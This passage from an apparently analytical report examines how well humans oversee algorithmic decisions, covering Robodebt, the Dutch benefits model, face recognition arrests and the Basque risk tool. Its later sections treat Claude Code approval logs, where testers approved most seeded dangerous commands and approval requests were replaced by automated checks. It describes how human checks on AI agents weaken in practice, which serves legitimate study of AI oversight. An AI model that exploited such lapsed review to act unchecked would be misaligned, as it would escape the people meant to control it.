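| Officers stopped the person, and the match was correct | 8 |

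The officers rejected 16 matches, an override rate of 38%, which was many times higher than in Poland. But 14 of the 22 people they stopped had been misidentified. If all 16 rejected matches were also wrong, the software made at least 30 mistakes and the officers caught about half of them. Fussey and Murray also saw officers on the street move to stop someone before their colleagues had finished checking the images, so the review could not have prevented those stops.

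The police objected to the report's tone and preferred to compare false alerts with the total number of faces scanned, which gave an error rate of about one in 1,000. That rate is useful to a passer-by who wants to know the chance of a false alert, but the share of alerts that are wrong is more useful for judging oversight, because officers review only the alerts. However, the sample was so small that a few different decisions would have changed the percentages considerably.

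### What police have changed since

London's police moved from trials of live facial recognition to regular use in January 2020 and have since expanded it greatly. Their own annual report for the year to September 2025 records more than three million faces scanned and just over 2,000 alerts, ten of them false. Even if the police missed some errors, the software and the way they use it appear to be much better than in the trials.

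More accurate software also makes the officers' review harder to assess. When about 99.5% of alerts are correct, careful and careless officers will have almost the same record. Eight of the ten false alerts concerned Black people. Ten cases are too few to establish the cause, but they are a good reason to test, for each group separately, whether officers catch errors.

The Los Angeles police ended the points program in 2019, after the department's inspector general criticized it, and stopped using PredPol in 2020, citing the cost. Brayne's findings therefore describe tools the department no longer uses, though officers probably still dislike being tracked.

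Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use only a person's profile or personality to predict whether they will commit a crime. The ban generally doesn't cover software that predicts where crime will happen, like the Dutch system, so intelligence officers elsewhere in Europe could still rewrite its predictions.

### Few sites and willing hosts

Most of this research needed an organization's permission. Cheng and colleagues thank Allegheny County for its openness and say other agencies are often reluctant to discuss even their internal policies. An agency that knows its oversight is nominal has a reason to keep researchers out, so published fieldwork probably makes oversight look somewhat better than it is. The Polish researchers had less cooperation at first, because the ministry refused to disclose the algorithm until a court ruled against it in 2016. They found some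 of the weakest oversight in any of these studies.

Organizations that host researchers can also improve the research. Without Allegheny's corrected data, Cheng and colleagues' accuracy result might have gone unchallenged. But the researchers depended heavily on the county to tell them which records to use.

People may behave differently when someone is watching. With a researcher in the room, a Polish counselor might ask all 16 questions, and a judge may want to tell an interviewer that no formula influences them. Such accounts are more convincing when other records support them. Pennsylvania's sentencing data are consistent with what Pruss's judges said, and the Polish interview times make it plausible that counselors were rushed.

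*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a study of an American agency, argues that researchers need fieldwork to understand how deadlines and shortages affect decisions.

Fieldwork at a few sites can't show how common a practice is, but researchers can use it to decide what to ask in a larger study. The Polish team used early findings from four counties to design its survey of 190 job centers. Counselors had described clients whose answers didn't fit the software's lists. In the survey, 61% of respondents said this happened in at least half of their interviews.

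## Inquiries, audits and investigative reporting

Commissions of inquiry, courts and reporters can often investigate an organization without the permission most fieldworkers need, so they can examine offices that would never have invited an observer. Some can also force an agency to hand over its emails. But these investigations seldom start until something has visibly gone wrong.

### The checks that Robodebt removed

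Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used its Robodebt scheme to demand money back from welfare recipients when a computer calculated that their wages had been too high for the benefits they received. A royal commission reported on the scheme in July 2023. The blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the report's overview, which describes the human checks in place before the scheme.

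The Department of Human Services had long compared people's reported income with what their employers told the tax office. Under the old process, a discrepancy was only a reason to investigate. Compliance officers picked about 20,000 files a year with large discrepancies and strong signs of overpayment. They read the file, contacted the person and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply details of the payments. They could raise a debt only after taking these steps. According to The New Daily's *Robodebt rushed royal commission hears* (2023), one official testified that the department had sometimes averaged people's income then too, but had checked more with employers before sending notices.

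This process covered only a small part of the discrepancies. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) quotes a November 2014 internal email saying that the tax data had flagged 260,000 customers for a single year, while the department could review about 30,000. The email proposed calculating debts automatically "without verification from employers".

The software did this by taking the pay an employer had reported for a period, often a whole year, and dividing it evenly among the fortnights. But the law based benefits on what a person had earned in each fortnight. Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses the job and truthfully reports no income for the other half. The year's pay is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. The software would count $1,000 as undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights when the person earned nothing.

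Recipients could correct the figures online. If they didn't respond, or if they confirmed the annual total because it was accurate, the department could raise a debt based on the average. The department had in effect transferred the review from an officer with legal power to obtain pay records to the person under suspicion, who might need payslips from five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep them for six months. Staff also left the compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online.

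The documents understated the use of averaging. The proposal that ministers approved in March 2015 did not mention it and falsely stated that the department would assess income as before. In 2017 a government lawyer defended averaging "as a last resort" for people who had ignored a chance to explain. By then the department's own figures showed that 76% of people who had gone through the online system (99,404 recipients) had debts based on averaging. The department could have predicted this, because only about 40% of people had made contact during the 2015 pilots.

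Senior officials therefore created the initial gap between Robodebt's documented role and its actual use. Frontline staff were among those who objected. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her superiors in vain before she retired in mid-2017, according to The Canberra Times. Luke Baker, who reviewed disputed decisions, testified that staff were not trained to review the averaged debts, according to *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*. Reviewers who don't know how the software produced a debt can hardly check it.

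### Why exposure did not end the scheme

The public learned about Robodebt's mistakes quickly. In September 2016 the department expanded the scheme from a trial with about 1,000 people to 20,000 notices a week, and by December the press was reporting many demonstrably wrong debts. That month the country's main federation of welfare charities wrote to the minister explaining the problem with averaging, but the scheme continued for almost three more years.

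One reason is that an official investigation cleared the system. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, began an inquiry in early 2017. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, gave the Ombudsman the lawyer's new defense of averaging but held back its own 2014 legal advice, which had warned that averaged debts might not comply with the law. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed it over but claimed, incorrectly, that the process had since changed to meet the concern. In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the system's rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers cited that conclusion against their critics from then on.

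In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official, had acted corruptly by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It made a similar finding against Mark Withnell for misleading officials in the other department while they prepared the 2015 proposal. It cleared the other four people the royal commission had referred. Neither Wilson nor Withnell is likely to face trial, because their key admissions to the anti-corruption commission are inadmissible in criminal proceedings.

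Individual appeals did little to stop the scheme. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly set aside debts because an average income couldn't prove what someone had actually earned. The department corrected those cases and carried on with the rest, which was easier because the tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions. In 2018 an outside law firm wrote in a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, and nobody had the firm finish it. When a recipient named Masterton went to the Federal Court in 2019, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case.

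A second court case, Amato, and new advice from the government's chief legal adviser ended the practice in November 2019. The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another $1.751 billion in debts. The Australian Government later accepted 56 recommendations from the royal commission, some only in principle. The proposals in Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) include publishing the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions and considering a body with the power to audit them. That power matters a good deal because officials misled the Ombudsman's inquiry, which is largely why it failed.

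### What Dutch reviewers knew about a flagged file

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, tax officials wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded back large sums. The scandal partly involved a risk classification model, software that learned from past cases which applications for childcare and rent benefits were likely to contain errors. Officials used it every month from April 2013 to November 2019 to choose applications for manual review.

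Ministerie van Financiën's *Kamerbrief inzake Voorstel van het lid Alkaya (SP)* (2021), a letter to parliament, says that staff, never the model, determined people's right to a benefit. But in September 2019 the head of the tax administration acknowledged to the Dutch data protection authority that the employee handling a case did not know why the system had selected it (Uijlenbroek, 2019, *uw inlichtingenverzoek inzake Belastingdienst/Toeslagen*). Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) likewise reports that staff couldn't see which information lay behind a score.

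Reviewers could decide on the benefit without knowing the reason for a score, because they had to check conditions such as the parents' working hours and whether they had paid their own share of the childcare costs. Not knowing the reason may even have kept reviewers from looking only for the problems the model had flagged. However, it also prevented them from noticing that the model had selected people for a bad reason. One of its indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and the data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful discrimination.

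The review results suggest that staff did more than sign off. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a government study, counts almost 93,000 selected applications. Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of them and left it unchanged or raised it in the rest. These figures don't establish that the oversight was careful, because until October 2019 staff applied the rules so strictly that parents who had left a small part of their own contribution unpaid could lose the whole benefit. A cut was therefore poor evidence that the model had found a serious error.

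The same study compared files that the model had selected with files that staff reviewed for other reasons, such as an unusually high benefit. It found no sign that reviewers were harsher with people the model had selected. For childcare benefit, when an applicant did not fully answer a request for evidence, staff sent a reminder in 71 of 221 cases from the model and 14 of 197 in the comparison group. They also phoned applicants or third parties somewhat more often in the model's cases.

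These findings have limits. The comparison group for rent benefit was unsuitable because staff there had requested evidence in only 12 of 600 cases. Two outside professors supervised the study, but the benefits agency's own employees did the coding, and they deliberately did not judge whether any decision was right. The results are consistent with both groups being treated fairly or both being treated harshly. In the childcare figures, about two-thirds of the selected applicants who failed to answer fully got no reminder, which points toward harsh treatment of both groups.

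The coders also found no information about nationality in the files. The reviewers may therefore have treated Dutch and foreign applicants alike, while the model kept sending them too many foreign applicants. They could then have overseen the decisions on applications while overseeing the model's selection in name only. Even perfectly fair reviews would not have corrected the selection, because being selected was itself a disadvantage. New applicants, for instance, waited for their money during the review.

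The reviewers were supposed to be a check on the model, but their decisions also shaped it, because each month's reviews gave it new examples of correct and incorrect applications to learn from. If strict reviewers marked an application as incorrect over a trivial fault, the model would treat similar families as risky. Staff also put some people on a watchlist, which sent every change those people made for manual review, and the results of those reviews were added to the training examples too.

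*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* also reports that officials used the scores for more than choosing files to review. Consultants later found that this wider use had not directly led to cuts. A parliamentary inquiry added that the agency had confused the risk of an error, which the model was built to estimate, with the risk of fraud.

The model did not cause most of the scandal, however. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, the investigations of whole childcare providers, which affected many parents, did not use it. Of the more than 80,000 people the model selected, the government has recognized about 5,500 as victims. Amnesty International also describes the model as a small part of the affair. The strict rules could ruin a family whether or not the model had selected its file for review.

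The scandal became public in 2018, five years after the model was first used, although parents, lawyers, whistleblowers and the national ombudsman had already warned about it. The cabinet resigned over it in January 2021, but parliament did not obtain the model's documents until November 2021. The government conceded in reply that staff had applied the law too strictly but maintained that staff, not the software, had made the decisions, and both claims appear to be true.

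### Arrests after a face recognition match

American police departments that use face recognition commonly have a written rule that a match is only a lead and that officers need other evidence before making an arrest. The Washington Post examined 23 departments that kept detailed records and reported in January 2025 that 15 of them, in 12 states, had arrested people identified by software without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own policy. One officer's report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

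The Post also reviewed the eight wrongful arrests then known. Ordinary police work, such as checking an alibi or comparing tattoos, would probably have cleared most of the eight people before they were arrested. Police in the St. Louis area arrested one of them, Christopher Gatlin, for an assault on a security guard. The local policy warned officers not to base a decision on a match alone. A detective showed photographs to the guard, who had suffered a brain injury in the attack, and the guard picked Gatlin. He spent 16 months in jail, and prosecutors later dropped the charges.

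An officer in such a case can claim to have followed the rule because a witness identification looks like separate evidence, but the identification isn't independent of the software's match. The software searches for a face that resembles the culprit's, so a witness who then sees that face among several others is quite likely to choose it, whether or not the person is guilty. The identification therefore can't do much to correct a mistaken match.

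In June 2024, Detroit settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested in 2020. Under the settlement, police may not arrest someone based only on a face recognition match, or on a match followed directly by a photo lineup. They also agreed to audit their face recognition cases back to 2017.

Other departments have since repeated the mistake. In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams for indecent exposure after a face recognition match and a photo lineup. He was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described, and his phone's location data placed him miles away. The department said it never arrests anyone solely on the basis of face recognition. That may be literally true here, since the victim had picked out his photograph, but the height difference should have prompted someone to check.

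Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent more than five months in jail in 2025 over bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, after software linked her to the case. Her bank records showed she had been in Tennessee at the time. Under the usual rule, police are supposed to look for such an alibi before making an arrest.

Most of these cases became public because a wrongly accused person had a lawyer who demanded the evidence. Police often don't tell defendants that software suggested their name, so a defendant may never think to challenge the match. The Post's investigation is unusual because the reporters also obtained police records, so they could find arrests that had not led to a lawsuit.

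### A football match that never took place

In the West Midlands case, the police had not documented any role for the software. In October 2025 a safety committee in Birmingham barred supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a football match against Aston Villa. West Midlands Police had given the committee a report on the risks that referred to an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham, which had never taken place.

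Members of Parliament asked where the claim had come from. On January 6, 2026, the chief constable, Craig Guildford, told them that the force did not use AI and attributed the error to a Google search. He corrected himself in a letter to the same committee dated January 12, saying he had since learned that the match came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Guildford apologized and said he had not meant to deceive anyone.

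The invented match didn't by itself cause the ban. The police inspectorate found several other inaccuracies in the force's evidence and concluded that officers had looked for material to support a decision they already favored. The home secretary said she had lost confidence in Guildford, who retired two days later.

Anyone could have found the mistake by looking up West Ham's past fixtures, but nobody in the force corrected it before the report reached the committee. The chief constable couldn't have monitored how officers checked Copilot's answers while he believed they weren't using it. His denial may have been sincere, and if so, a register of the force's AI systems based on what its leaders knew would also have been wrong.

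### A police score on a judge's desk

Police in Spain's Basque Country have their own tool for assessing violence by partners, separate from VioGén and called EPV-R in its current version. An officer answers up to 20 questions about matters such as threats, weapons and jealousy, and the tool turns the answers into a risk level, which police use to decide how much protection a woman needs. *Judging the algorithm* (Valdivia, Hyde-Vaamonde and García Marcos, 2024) reports that police also send the result to court with the case file, and a judge sees it when deciding whether to issue a protection order.

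This is a milder case of repurposing than it first appears, because the tool's developers wrote in 2008 that judges could use it, as well as police and social workers. But they built it mainly for police, and Valdivia and colleagues found no training or guidelines for judges. The law requires judges to assess the danger themselves, so they need to know how much weight a score deserves. García Marcos, a co-author who was a judge in the region, could not find out what the scores he received were based on.

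The developers' figures show why this is a problem. They tested the original version on 1,081 men. Police had classed 269 of them as severely violent and 812 as less severely violent. The tool gave these results at the recommended cutoff.

| | Tool says severe | Tool says not severe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe according to police | 129 | 140 | 269 |
| Less severe according to police | 151 | 661 | 812 |
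| Total | 280 | 801 | 1,081 |

The tool missed 140 of the 269 severe cases, or 52%. A judge, however, sees only the result and wants to know what it implies about this man. Of the 801 men the tool classed as not severe, 140 (about 17%) were severe cases, compared with 25% of the whole group. A judge would therefore be badly mistaken to take "low risk" to mean there is little to worry about.

These numbers don't give the current tool's error rate, because the revised version uses a different scale, with up to 48 points and four risk levels. The test also compared the score with the severity of past violence, not with what the men did later. Valdivia and colleagues are right to call for an independent evaluation, but their statement that half of high-risk cases go undetected is stronger than the data support.

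The judge may also be unable to tell from the score how little the police knew. Officers need to ask only 12 of the 20 questions, and a later revision fills in missing answers with averages without indicating this in the result. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country*, officers may raise the risk level but never lower it, and the police don't record how often they raise it. Nobody can therefore calculate an override rate for this tool.

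García Marcos recalls a case in which a man watched his former partner's home from a bench and rang her doorbell at night. The tool rated the risk as low because there were no weapons or physical violence, but he judged it to be high and granted a protection order. His review was clearly more than nominal. However, this is the recollection of one judge who was interested enough in the tool to help write a paper about it. Another judge with an hour to decide might have hesitated, particularly if the man's lawyer pointed out that the police considered the risk low.

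The Basque police defend the tool. Their chief inspector told AlgorithmWatch that no woman under the force's protection had been murdered since 2011. That is little evidence of what happened to the women whom the tool rated too low to receive much protection. Twenty women died in gender-based killings in the region from 2011 to 2020, and the public statistics don't show which of them had police protection.

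### Two withdrawn court orders

Two American federal judges withdrew rulings in July 2025 after lawyers noticed serious errors in them. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had issued an opinion with made-up quotations in a securities case. An order by Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programs and named people who had nothing to do with the case. Neither judge publicly explained the errors at first. Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, then wrote to both and published their answers in October.

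Neals wrote in his letter that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against his chambers' policy. Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both judges said the drafts had reached the public docket before the usual checks. Neals has since put that policy in writing, and Wingate now requires a second review and printed copies of every cited case.

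Parties normally take a judge's signature to mean that a judge has considered the ruling. In both cases the office routinely reviewed drafts, but nothing prevented staff from publishing an unreviewed one. The second review in Wingate's chambers will help only if it is harder to skip than the first.

The federal judiciary's administrative office had already issued interim guidance on July 31, 2025. It allows courts to use AI but warns them against delegating core judicial functions to it, such as deciding cases. It also instructs users to verify AI output and encourages each court to adopt its own policy, but leaves much to individual judges. Withdrawn orders reveal only the users whose mistakes were caught by a party to the case, so surveys are needed to estimate how many court staff use chatbots without telling anyone.

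### How long each departure lasted

The time to discovery ranged from days to more than a decade.

| Case | Start of the practice | Time until public exposure | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US court orders | June and July 2025 | Days or weeks for the errors, about three months for the AI use | Lawyers in the cases, then a senator's questions |
| West Midlands Police | Autumn 2025 | About three months for the AI use | Questions from members of Parliament |
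| Robodebt | Pilots in 2015, full rollout in September 2016 | About three months from full rollout | Complaints and press reports |
| Face recognition arrests | Different in each department | Months or years | Lawsuits and police records |
| Dutch risk model | April 2013 | About five years for the wider scandal | Parents, lawyers and whistleblowers, then official inquiries |
| Basque EPV-R | 2007 or 2009, depending on the source | At least 13 years | A judge working with researchers |

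Mistakes were found fastest when someone with a reason to look for them could see the output. Lawyers check the citations in a ruling that goes against their client. Robodebt's recipients knew what they had earned, so many recognized a false debt as soon as the letter arrived. Dutch parents, by contrast, never saw their risk scores, and a Basque woman whose case the tool underrates may not know that the score influenced the judge.

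People also tended to discover the error before the software's part in it. The lawyers in the American cases knew within weeks that quotations were false, but only the judges' letters established that staff had used AI. If an AI error looks like an ordinary human one and nobody insists on an explanation, people will record it as a clerical mistake.

Robodebt shows that a flaw can be exposed years before it is corrected. Journalists described the central flaw in the scheme's first months, but they couldn't force the department to release its legal advice or stop using averages, as litigation eventually could. But a department may keep an unlawful practice going for a long time by settling each case or reducing the debt to zero before a judge can rule.

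### Why known failures can't be counted

Inquiries follow harm, and usually only harm that somebody noticed and could prove, so these cases are not a representative sample of how organizations use software.

Suppose there are *N* offices using decision software. Let *q* be the share whose oversight is nominal and *d* the chance that such an office is ever exposed. The expected number of known failures is then

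*K* = *N* × *q* × *d*

If 30 failures are known among 10,000 offices, it could be that 3% of offices have nominal oversight and one in ten of those is exposed (10,000 × 0.03 × 0.10 = 30). It could just as well be that 30% have nominal oversight and one in 100 of those is exposed. We can't tell from the number of scandals how common nominal oversight is, because nobody knows what share of cases is exposed.

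Some kinds of departure are also more likely to be exposed than others. An office that approves whatever its software recommends has only nominal oversight, but if the software is accurate, there are few obvious victims and the office may never attract an inquiry. Under-use is even rarer among known scandals. When Pennsylvania's judges ignored their sentencing tool, no defendant had an obvious reason to complain. Public inquiries therefore probably overstate how often nominal oversight is combined with bad software, and they provide almost no evidence of how often staff ignore software altogether.

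Inquiries into failed agencies also have trouble establishing causes. An investigator who finds unexplained scores and overworked staff is likely to blame them for the failure, even though agencies that never had a scandal may have them too. The Dutch file study is valuable because it also covered reviews that didn't involve the model. This made it possible to check whether reviewers were harsher after the model had selected someone, and the study found no sign that they were.

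The Washington Post's investigation comes closest to a count, since its reporters worked from police records as well as known victims. They found at least one uncorroborated arrest in 15 of 23 departments (65%), but that isn't an estimate for American police in general. Departments that keep and release detailed records are unusual, and may be more careful than others or use the software more. The figure also doesn't measure how often officers break the rule. Estimating that would require a random sample of all arrests that followed a match, including those where the suspect was guilty.

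## Usage logs and surveys from workplaces with general-purpose AI

The invented football match and the withdrawn court orders became public because outsiders checked the AI output. Surveys and usage logs can also cover workplaces where nobody has done such checks. Many of those workplaces use general-purpose AI, which has a much vaguer documented role than a risk score does.

A risk score usually informs one decision, so a manual can specify who reads it and what they must do next. A chatbot such as ChatGPT can summarize a case file, draft a refusal letter, or suggest whether to refuse. If an office buys it for drafting and writes nothing about the other tasks, it's hard to say whether a caseworker who asks it for a recommendation is repurposing it. Staff can also use their own chatbots on their phones, and these have no documented role if the employer doesn't know about them.

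An *AI agent* can take actions such as running commands or sending messages. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's developers can choose how independently it works, whatever its capabilities. Users make part of that choice too. A software developer using an agent may approve every command in one session and leave it to work alone for half an hour in the next, and the policy "a developer supervises the agent" would cover both sessions.

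Many employees have little guidance on using AI. HRD's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* describes a May 2026 survey of 1,020 employees in which only 21% said they had clear AI guidelines for their role. Fortune (2026) reports that 34% of workers didn't know which tools their employer had approved and only 21% had ever received a warning about AI policy, yet 78% of executives wanted to discipline people for unapproved use.

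### What employees admit to

The largest survey of how employees use AI is *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG. It covers more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, who answered between November 2024 and January 2025. Of those who used AI at work, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer (some used both).

The survey asked AI users how often they had done various things at work. The widely quoted results count everyone who gave an answer other than "never", including those who answered "rarely".

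| What AI users said they had done at work | Ever | Sometimes or more often |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on AI output without evaluating it | 66% | 42% |
| Uploaded company information to a public AI tool | 48% | 34% |
| Used AI in ways that could be considered inappropriate | 47% | 31% |
| Used AI in ways that broke policies or guidelines | 44% | 31% |

In addition, 57% had not been fully open about their use, for instance by presenting AI-generated content as their own, and 56% had used AI without knowing whether it was allowed.

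These percentages leave out the 27% of employees who never used AI at work. If everyone else answered the question about policies, the 44% who had broken them amount to about a third of all employees.

Inappropriate use was most common where employers had banned generative AI (67%), followed by workplaces with a policy to guide its use (56%) and those with no policy (33%). The report cites this as a sign that bans may not work. Part of the difference may be a matter of definition, since any use breaks a ban and employees without a policy have none to break. Employers may also have introduced bans because staff were already uploading confidential files. Some employees do obey restrictions. Of the employees who never used AI at work, 14% said one reason was that the tools were not approved or allowed.

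Self-reports can err in both directions. The University of Melbourne and KPMG note that even in an anonymous survey, people may hide behavior they think others would disapprove of. But the question about relying on output is broad enough to include someone who once accepted a suggested subject line without thinking. That person could give the same answer as a caseworker who copies a chatbot's reasons into a refusal letter, so the 66% is a poor measure of over-reliance in decisions about people.

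### Why newer surveys disagree

Deloitte's 2026 survey of 25,000 UK workers is the most useful successor so far, partly because Deloitte plans to repeat it every six months. According to Telecompaper's *New Deloitte study highlights scale of shadow AI use by UK workers*, the survey ran from May 7 to June 10, and almost a third of workers used generative AI without their employer knowing, a practice often called "shadow AI". Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that, on a narrower question, almost one in ten had used a tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of.

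If both figures refer to all workers, at least two-thirds of those who used AI without their employer's knowledge didn't think they were using a forbidden tool. But TechRadar's *‘Spend time humanizing the output... then shut up’* describes the "nearly a third" as a share of AI users. Since 63% of the workers had used AI at work, nearly a third of AI users would be only about a fifth of all workers.

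TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* reports a far higher figure for forbidden use. In a survey for the software company PagerDuty, 66% of office professionals had used AI tools they thought were not permitted. Office staff probably use AI more than other workers, but this can't explain the whole gap, because those who admitted forbidden use to Deloitte make up just 16% even when counted as a share of AI users only. The PagerDuty figure should be treated with caution, since the company sells software to IT departments, which may welcome evidence that they need more control. The same caution applies to a survey by Ricoh, an office technology company. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reports that half of workers in that survey used unapproved tools every month.

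Unapproved use isn't always secret. In an August 2025 survey of 1,003 American workers by the news site Cybernews, described by MarketingProfs, 59% said they used AI tools their employer hadn't approved, but 57% said their direct manager knew about such use and supported it. Using these tools departs from company policy, though workers whose managers supported it could fairly say they had permission.

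Tracking software can partly check what people say about their AI use. Claims Journal reports that the security firm Cyberhaven, which tracks how data moves at hundreds of companies, found that a third of employees reached AI tools through personal accounts. Almost 40% of their interactions with AI involved sensitive data. But companies that pay for tracking may be unusually worried about leaks. An employment lawyer also told Claims Journal that employers often have no evidence when staff use ChatGPT on their own phones.

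Unapproved use is evidently common, but the surveys are too inconsistent to show whether a tenth of workers or most of them use forbidden tools. They also contain little evidence of how much an AI's answer affects a decision.

### Clicking "approve"

Logs record what users did, including things they might not admit to. Some of the most detailed published figures are about Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software on a developer's computer. Until August 2026, by default it required approval before running a command or changing a file.

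Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later Anthropic publication, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%.

A 97% acceptance rate is equivalent to a 3% override rate for risk scores, and it is just as ambiguous because most of a coding agent's commands are harmless, such as listing files or running a test. The rise from 93% is also hard to interpret, partly because the mix of users who still saw approval requests may have changed. By mid-2026, 25% of interactive sessions started with these requests switched off, and nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let certain commands run without approval. Some of those rules allowed any Python program, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything.

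Anthropic also ran a test in which a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in an artificial environment. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

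With so many testers, chance could shift the catch rate by only about two percentage points either way. How closely the test resembles ordinary work matters more. The testers had none of their own files to lose, which may have made them careless. But they knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and that should have made them more careful. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing the approval requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in a low catch rate. Even so, the catch rate in real work would have to be several times higher for these approvals to be a dependable safeguard.

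### How frequent requests can teach people to accept

Users can stop reading approval requests without being tired, although Anthropic calls the problem "approval fatigue". If a developer received 100 requests a day and one in 1,000 was dangerous, a dangerous request would arrive about once every ten working days. At 20 seconds each, reading the requests properly would take about 33 minutes a day, or about five and a half hours for every dangerous one found. Clicking "approve" without reading would let the work continue immediately and almost never have a bad result. After a few weeks, the developer would have learned, correctly, that the next request is very probably safe, and would have lost the habit of reading closely enough to catch a dangerous one.

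The fall from 17% to 5% fits this explanation, but it could also have occurred because the testers who reached 50 requests had been clicking fastest from the start. Choosing the timing of the dangerous command at random would help to separate the two explanations, but Anthropic doesn't say in its account whether the vendor did this.

Claude Code's users were much more demanding about plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent presented for whole tasks. Plans appear less often than requests to run a command, and users can compare them with what they wanted done. In the experiments on risk scores, people likewise resisted bad advice best when they had separate evidence to judge it by. But the 39% doesn't show how many bad plans users would have caught, because rejecting a plan is often a matter of taste and nobody deliberately put errors in these plans.

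### Interrupting instead of approving

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which analyzes millions of interactions, offers a more favorable interpretation of users who stop approving each step. New users of Claude Code let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions of experience.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but by watching the work and stepping in when needed instead of approving each action.

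This is plausible, since a supervisor who trusts a colleague doesn't approve every sentence they write. But the interruption rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is measured per turn, not per action. Suppose a newcomer's turn contains four actions and an experienced user's contains 20. Interrupting 5% of the newcomer's turns would mean 1.25 interruptions per 100 actions, while interrupting 9% of the experienced user's turns would mean 0.45. These action counts are invented, but if experienced users give the agent longer tasks, they could interrupt more turns and still check less of the work.

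Anthropic's own model sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. Users interrupted in 17% of cases because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they already had enough help. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but many interruptions had little to do with catching errors.

Experienced users may also differ from newer ones in more than what they have learned. The data on approvals cover only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the February publication had averaged about five a day. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. It also acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise because developers can test it before release. A benefits office can't run a similar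 test to check whether a family was entitled to its payment.

The February study and the August experiment are compatible, because users may be poor at judging the fiftieth command but quite good at noticing that a whole task is going wrong. Testing this would require seeding a dangerous action into sessions that run without approval requests and counting how many experienced users stop it in time. Users would have to stop an action such as deleting a database with no backup before it happens, because it can't be undone.

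Anthropic also examined the agents that other companies build on its models. On the simplest tasks, 87% of the agents' actions had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. The difference is unsurprising, because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes mislabeled actions with no human involvement as having some.

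### What a log leaves out

A log can record each click, the time before it, and every interruption. A very short time before a click can prove that nobody read the request, as with the 1.2-second reviews of insurance claims. A long time doesn't prove that someone read it.

Logs also don't show whether a user understands what they read. A developer who reads every word of a command without knowing what it does will leave the same record as an expert. Logs may miss careful review too. Anthropic points out that an agent that seems to operate alone may have a person checking its work later, in a system the company can't see.

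The companies that hold the logs decide which figures outsiders see. Anthropic says its data exist "because we chose to build the infrastructure to collect it". In February it used those data to argue against rules that would require people to approve every action, and in August it used new data to support removing most approval requests. Both conclusions suit Anthropic, whose agents are more useful when they run longer without stopping. They could still be correct, and the 13.6% catch rate reflects poorly on the safeguard that Anthropic had offered by default until then. But outsiders can't recalculate the figures from private logs or know which other figures the company examined and left out.

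### Who reads the finished code

Approving an agent's commands is separate from reviewing the code it writes. In many companies, developers propose merging finished code into the main program through a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews before the merge. A company that stops requiring approval for each command can still rely on this review.

Anthropic describes several customers that let agents work unattended. At Nuro, agents work overnight and return pull requests for engineers to review in the morning. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer named Kai runs three or four sessions at once, with an automated check replacing manual approvals, and looks in when necessary. When the agent reviews someone else's pull request on Kai's behalf, Kai goes back to checking each item. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes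 changes to systems that customers depend on.

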